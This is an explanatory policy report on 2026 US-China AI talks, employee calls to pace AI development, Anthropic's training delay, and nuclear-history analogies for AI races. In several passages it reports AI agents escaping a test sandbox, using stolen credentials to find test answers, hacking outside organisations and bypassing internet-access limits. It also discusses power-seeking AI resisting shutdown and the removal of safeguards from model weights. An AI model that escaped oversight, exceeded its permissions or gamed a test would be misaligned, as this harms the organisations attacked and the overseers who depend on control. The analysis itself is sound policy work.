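Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September 2026, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the United States and China had held the first round of a new dialogue on AI that month. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI.

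Trump made clear he was not offering to share technology or slow down. He told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and said China wanted to stop American progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

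The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems during the summer without anyone at the company intending it. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was accidental.

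A telephone line cannot solve this problem unless people know when to use it. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the governments had not said what kind of incident would count or what they would tell each other. Two months later, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

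The two sides had somewhat different hopes for the second round. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, China wanted a shared definition of a major risk and rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what consequences if it does not. China also wanted more countries to have a say.

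In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain a slower pace under a wider range of conditions if each sees the other's progress promptly. Neither government could learn from accident reports how far the other's AI models had advanced. Exchanging testing methods might eventually help, but only if the two sides also exchanged results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so it is hard to know what either leader thinks he has promised.

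The new limits on renting chips took effect on the day of that meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China nevertheless promised closer cooperation on AI, and suggests Beijing saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to prevent further controls.

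The second round of the AI dialogue was separate from the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, and a Caixin column of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), described it as due that month. Both articles appeared before the planned date, so neither confirms whether the meeting took place.

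## Dissent in AI companies and the call to slow development

In July 2026, while the American and Chinese governments were each trying to get ahead in AI, more than 1,100 employees of American AI companies signed a public letter asking for a way to slow its development. In September the head of Anthropic proposed a plan for doing so. AI workers had protested before, but mostly about who used their work or what they were allowed to say about it.

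### Project Maven and the "Right to Warn"

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon found other contractors. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as "Right to Warn", six of them anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. According to The Hill, they wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". OpenAI had released most former employees from such agreements a few weeks earlier, after press reports,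 so the letter did not cause that change. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and companies cannot drop it as Google dropped its promise. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the law.

### Anthropic under pressure in February 2026

In early 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then blacklisted Anthropic, which kept the limits and went to court.

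TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Employees of both companies accused officials of playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI signed an agreement with the department anyway. The employees could share their positions with each other but had no power to commit their managers. Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of uses it objected to and lost it government business, but did not deprive the military of advanced AI.

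The same month, Anthropic weakened a promise of its own. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if the danger comes from the most capable model, a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for pausing will seldom be met, and is least likely to be met in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

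### The letter of 28 July

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

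The letter was an unusual form of dissent because many of the signatories' employers agreed with it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

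Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the evening of publication, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

About 4 per cent of the three companies' employees had signed the letter, with senior researchers heavily represented. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with it or never seen it. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

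Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter far too mild. He objected to its language about realising AI's potential when many experts see a serious chance that AI will destroy civilisation, and to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean anything from today's security breaches to human extinction. Mowshowitz, who shares many of his fears, replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because it let people agree to prepare even if they disagreed about the size of the danger or whether it was time to act.

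One missing tool is a common measure of speed, since companies cannot keep to a pace they cannot define. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a candidate in November. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure means a better model. It is easy to calculate, but it captures little of what a model learns in later stages of training, when developers teach it to solve problems and use tools, so a company could respect a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable.

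### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

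Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
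2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Siegler (2026) recalls in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in July Hassabis had proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

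Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he doubted that research would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding models would protect people from their misuse, but it would do nothing about accidents inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began. Rivals would also go longer without seeing each other's progress, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

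A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill all humans. He left before his shares in the company vested, so his protest cost him money. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing fears about AI to a wide public. Amodei did not mention the resignation among his reasons, and there is no good evidence that it changed his mind.

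### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

President Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that a smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues, however, that at most one country can win the race, that it may not be the United States, and that even the winner could lose control of the AI it built.

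Trump's administration did accept some restraint. In June it restricted who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, whereas Amodei wanted to limit how quickly companies developed the next ones. A government trying to stay ahead of China can accept limits on use much more easily than limits on the pace of development.

The plan also met suspicion in China, where the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wanted to combine pacing with restrictions on chips for China and measures against distillation, so that a slower United States would keep its lead.

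On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei later noted that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An auditor could in principle check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, but neither the accord nor the dialogue with China that began that month set one.

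### What the letters caused and what the incidents caused

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a week before the letter appeared. Two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to look for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

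KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar failures that other companies then discovered or admitted. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a case in August. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

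The idea of pacing AI development predates the attack. In research published in June, Anthropic had already argued that the world lacked the tools to do it, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter made the same complaint in nearly the same words. The attack probably made people more willing to sign, and it clearly changed some opinions. Mowshowitz had opposed forcing companies to slow down, but after the attack he thought OpenAI might have to stop work until it had fixed its models.

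The incidents affected OpenAI's conduct much more directly than any letter did. After the July attack, OpenAI shut away the unreleased model involved. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent in training bypassed its limits on internet access, and it later said it had lost ground to competitors as a result, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). It would have been under great pressure to take steps like these even without any letter.

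Employees had more visible influence on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that the company halted the release because its researchers raised safety concerns. Test results supported those concerns, showing that the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users set. Such evidence can turn an employee's general worry into a company's decision about a particular product.

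Embedded evaluators are the best example of a change the campaign itself achieved. An accident does not by itself lead a company to open its offices to outsiders, and OpenAI promised to do so only after Amodei had gone first. The evaluators also gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

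### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, a few weeks after METR's finding, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by then. He called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are close to each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

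UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, and trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the delay.

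This was an actual sacrifice rather than a promise about the future. But it does not show that Anthropic would pause while behind, because by most measures it was leading or close to the lead that autumn. Its revised policy still allows for a pause in that situation.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, undergo testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from taking over AI research completely, and the government could block the training or release of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

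OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It suggested capping how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the cap as safety methods improved. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Neither company committed to a pace that depended on the other's, so the statements did not amount to the kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh analyse.

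### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Some critics think the companies are asking for rules that would shield them from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for everyone to slow down. It also wanted the government to require testing practices that it had already adopted and its rivals would have to develop from scratch.

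Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have government authority, while Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access at any time. Karpf expects the evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, because they have the same skills as the engineers at neighbouring desks but earn a fraction of the pay. He thinks the arrangement looks more like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

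The November essay answers part of this by proposing that the law require evaluators. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for a single weak national rule and immunity from liability. A limit on the most capable models would also bind the leaders first and give others time to catch up.

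The critics have a stronger case against the rest of the package. Testing and audits cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and measures against distillation protect Anthropic's revenue as well as American security. Days before the July letter, other companies had signed a statement in favour of open-weight models. Anthropic did not, though Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban. Much depends on where a law would set its thresholds, because newcomers would have little to complain about if it covered only the few companies at the frontier.

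Investors did not punish Anthropic for delaying training. The company had raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence of why people bought, but it does not suggest that they expected a six-week delay to ruin the company.

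### What AI researchers can bargain with

The scientists who petitioned against using the atomic bomb had one employer, and the army decided who could sign the petition and when it was forwarded. AI researchers can publish a letter online and have it in the newspapers the same day. They can also change jobs. Karpf mentions Anthropic advertisements offering new recruits around $400,000 a year, and offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to leading engineers.

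AI companies are short of talent, so they have to care what researchers think of them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The account is his own and makes his company look good, but the talent shortage makes it plausible. The Chicago scientists had much less work to withhold in July 1945, since their laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb.

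The same freedom makes it hard to slow the whole industry. A researcher who moves to a rival brings skills that speed up its work, and one who leaves AI gives up any influence inside the industry. Employees who own shares also lose money if their company falls behind. Dissenting employees have had the most success when they asked for something a competitor could not easily exploit, such as outside evaluators or the right to speak. When they opposed a military use of AI, another company was willing to supply it. When they and their employers asked for help with slowing down, they depended on a president who could overrule them, as Truman had overruled his advisers on the hydrogen bomb.

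The bargaining power of AI companies' employees may also be temporary. By June 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems. Governments in the 1940s could not have replaced their physicists with machines, but an AI company that automates its research will have less to fear from a mass resignation. Automated research is what the July signatories most wanted to be able to slow, and it would make it easier for companies to ignore them.

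## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for the most powerful AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A year later, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. OpenAI's leaders drew on nuclear history to argue for joint control, while the commission drew on it to argue for building AGI first. That history can help decide between the proposals only if the conditions that shaped it also exist for AI.

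### What scholars take from nuclear history

Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups, according to the problem they hope to solve:

- **The early years of a technology.** From Soviet spying at Los Alamos, Ord concludes that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI. Their ideas would leak, and rivals would be too close behind to allow a pause. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that makes one country's lead permanent.
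- **Strategy between rival states.** One proposal, "Chips for Peace", borrows from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that did not join.
- **International institutions.** Many of these works discuss an atomic energy agency for AI, but most doubt that governments could copy the original. It has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software changes faster than uranium and is harder to monitor.
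- **Safety rules within one country.** These works draw on nuclear power plants more than on bombs. They suggest that a developer should have to show that its risks are below a set limit, report accidents and near misses, and carry liability for disasters.

Hatz finds the last group quite optimistic. That makes sense, because a national regulator has the authority to give a company orders, which no international body has over a great power.

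Hatz argues that scholars mostly compare AI with nuclear weapons in ways that do not require a close resemblance, in reply to critics who often object that the two are too different to compare. Scholars borrow terms such as deterrence and stability to help describe how the two situations differ. They learn from failures, including policies that worked for nuclear weapons but would not work for AI. They also point out that serious people once proposed international ownership of uranium mines, which makes equally ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss.

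Her sample includes only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it cannot show how many scholars find the comparison useful. It would omit a scholar who rejected the comparison in a paragraph. Her argument also covers only some uses of history. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan can inspire a proposal for AI however different the technologies are, but using the American monopoly to predict how long a lead in AI will last requires that similar causes determine how long each lasts.

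### What governments can count and separate

Anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, which is impossible with plutonium. But training and running a model still take chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear inspections Hatz reviews, thinks governments could make checking compliance with an AI treaty no bigger a problem than those nuclear inspectors have handled before. To do so, they would have to focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

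This reply is strong for the training of new frontier models but weak for existing ones, because chip controls cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that developers have already downloaded. Even for training, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect control to weaken as algorithms become more efficient and developers learn to spread training over many sites. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival, perhaps for longer than General Groves's uranium purchases did.

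A second objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, but one that gave up advanced AI would also lose its many civilian uses. Supporters of the comparison answer that a treaty could ban particular uses or abilities and allow the rest. Hickey (2024), also in Hatz's review, studied a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles and concluded that such bans depend on inspectors being able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. He suggests developing technical features that would make this easier for AI systems.

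Anthropic tried something similar when it released Fable 5 to the public with its hacking abilities blocked. But those abilities were still in the model's weights, and anyone who has a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards, as someone did with GLM-5.3. The gas centrifuge is a better precedent here than the bomb, because the same plant can make fuel or bomb material, and inspectors have to keep returning to check which one its owners are making.

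### Companies in the lead

Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private companies build frontier models. This difference matters less than it may seem, because governments can take control quickly, as the American army did with fission research in 1942 and the commerce secretary did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

AI companies' need for customers is a more lasting difference. The Manhattan Project had no customers, so it could keep its methods secret and still achieve its purpose. An AI company that kept its models to itself would have no income to pay for new ones. Once it sells access, rivals can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. A company can protect itself by hiding a model's reasoning or keeping its best model for internal use, but then regulators and the public also see less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to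 encourage this kind of secrecy and to make public debate about the risks harder.

Because private companies lead AI development, they also affect what governments believe about their rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that much of the lobbying over a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, which knows more about AI than the public does and benefits from policies meant to beat China. Some of those lobbying probably believe what they say. Groves also had a personal stake in his forecasts and knew things that others could not check. But he underestimated his rival, while companies that want support have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

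### Short leads and AI that builds AI

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, but the American lead over China in AI is only a few months. A lead this short gives the leader little time to exploit it and rivals less reason to fear it.

The usual reply is that a lead of a few months could become very valuable if AI does the research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI work day and night, each doing excellent AI research at 100 times human speed. It calls fully automatic research of this kind an "intelligence recursion". Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a year would bring a decade's worth of development, and a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress, which is longer than the American monopoly on the bomb lasted.

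Nothing in the nuclear cases resembles this. Reactors produced plutonium for later bombs, but people had to design those bombs. If the reply is right, the history of short nuclear leads is a poor guide to AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. There may be no single step at which AI becomes decisive. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Each improvement may also take more computing power than the last, which would make catching up easier than pulling away. Rivals can also steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the fifth level can withstand the most determined operations of the strongest states.

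They accept that none of this is conclusive. Companies may improve their security, perhaps with the help of AI. A small lead could also grow quickly if better algorithms keep leading to better ones. The evidence so far shows a more modest effect, since METR estimated that speed at Anthropic had doubled, well short of a tenfold increase.

A large lead in AI is decisive only if a country can turn it into military power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear submarines and missile launchers even against an opponent with superintelligence. If he is right, the country behind in the race would keep its ability to retaliate. But its leaders might still act rashly in a crisis if they feared losing that ability.

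### The missing Hiroshima

Several scholars in Hatz's review note that no event has produced agreement about the dangers of AI the way Hiroshima did for the bomb. The Hugging Face attack and the similar accidents that other companies admitted in 2026 changed some minds, but they killed nobody. People could reasonably see them either as ordinary security failures or as early signs of something much worse.

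The difference is real, but Hiroshima did less for international control than the objection implies. Stalin responded by expanding the Soviet programme, and the talks on the Baruch Plan still failed. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from everyone else. A disaster might persuade governments that AI is dangerous without helping them agree on what to do, and a successful military use of AI would probably make them race harder.

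*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival to stop it from building one. But for the same reason, they are less likely to guard against losing control of their own systems.

### How loss of control changes the value of winning

A nuclear weapon has no aims, and it does harm when someone uses it or an accident sets it off. Advanced AI may be different, because developers train a model by rewarding behaviour and cannot be sure what goals it learns. A very capable system with the wrong goals would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help with almost any goal. The country that won the race could then suffer as badly as the countries that lost.

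Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 40 per cent gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though the respondents were judging a kind of system none of them had seen.

The nearest nuclear parallel to losing control of AI is the fear at Los Alamos that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. They worry that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more if the alternative seemed to be defeat. Even a government that adopted Compton's limit would not know whether it was exceeding it. The physicists understood the reactions well enough to calculate the danger, but nobody can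 yet do this for loss of control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how such risks change the decision to race. They give each outcome a score for the country making the choice, then revise the scores in two steps:

| Outcome for the country | The case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After also doubting a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
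| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Counting the risks makes the outcome worse when both race, but each country is still tempted to race. In the last version, a country that races alone does no better than if neither raced, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

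That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the last column, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). A country that was at all unsure whether its rival would hold back would therefore still race, unless its own choice affected the rival's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, because it persuades the rival that racing is necessary. In their scoring, a country gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not the country itself races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of holding back if the country races. Racing then scores 1.4 on average (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). Restraint scores three times the chance that the rival holds back too, so it is better if that chance is above about 47 per cent.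 The 20 per cent is invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores means much. But the example shows that the case for restraint depends on how far one side's restraint encourages the other's, and therefore on whether the other side can see it.

Supporters of racing answer that a rival's victory could be worse than the risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use part of it for safety work and then negotiate from a stronger position. The strength of this argument depends on how a government compares defeat with loss of control. A government that thinks them equally bad will accept almost any risk to avoid defeat. But if it thinks human extinction is much worse, a shared race may score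 below zero in the table, and then holding back is better even against a rival that races.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan that China would wait while the United States built superintelligence, and that an American government with such power would remain democratic and care about safety. The paper shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*, so the two works are not independent. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 offers Aschenbrenner some support, since a leading developer gave up part of its lead for safety. But that was a company's voluntary choice, made while the president was insisting that the country had to win.

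People also disagree about whether faster development helps safety research. Supporters of racing say that researchers learn more from stronger models and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level before more dangerous ones replace them. Much safety work also consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, which is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping when it finds them.

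### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a race for dominance, but they do not expect governments to hold back voluntarily. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to disable its project by secretly spoiling its training runs, openly attacking its computers or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They think the great powers are already close to this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

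The analogy with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas a state that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, relying on intelligence about what is happening inside a building. This is closer to preventive attack than to deterrence. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

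A threat meant to deter a rival's AI activity has to meet several conditions that nuclear deterrence met more easily. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that states would need clear limits on AI activity, a way to see when a rival crosses them, and the ability and will to respond. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run for a dangerous model may look much like one for a harmless model.

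Security would also have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the weights, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. Companies have good reason to improve it further, as Anthropic has been doing during its six-week delay. If they managed to keep foreign governments out, those governments could only threaten to bomb data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have seldom caused severe damage to chosen targets, even in wars between countries skilled at them.

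A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes war between China and the United States over harmless-looking work as hard to imagine. It argues that war is easier to imagine if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself at great speed, because the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Deterrence would therefore be most believable at the very end of a race, when a mistake would also be most dangerous.

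Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states maintain the arrangement by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting others see what happens inside them. These precautions are sensible but require a good deal of cooperation. Rivals who could inspect each other's data centres would already have much of what they needed to check an agreement on pacing, and such an agreement would carry less risk of war.

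Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think deterrence deserves study because it could slow the most advanced projects, giving researchers and governments time to prepare. They cannot say whether it would carry a greater risk of nuclear escalation than an open race. Deterrence would probably be temporary, since projects will become harder to find and stop as they need fewer chips.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

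Nuclear rivals also helped each other avoid accidents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away how the weapons worked.

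Later attempts to share safety technology had mixed results. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. In the 1990s the United States helped Russia with more complex safety and security technology but withheld it from China. Ding's explanation is that engineers cannot pass on complex safety technology in a document. They have to work together, which risks revealing secrets about each country's weapons, so the two countries need to trust each other first. The need for tacit knowledge therefore slows the spread of safety technology as well as the spread of weapons.

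Such trust takes years to build and depends on politics. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, partly on protection against terrorists. The American and Chinese governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, rivalry between the two countries has since derailed official cooperation, though experts met unofficially at the centre in July 2026. Both countries still have good reason to fear nuclear terrorism, but that shared danger was not enough to keep the official work going.

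For AI, Ding's argument implies that rivals will most easily share methods that a developer can explain without revealing how it trains its models. Such methods may be hard to find. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more capable. Tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons may reveal sensitive facts about those weapons. Partners who develop software together could also hide weaknesses in it to exploit later.

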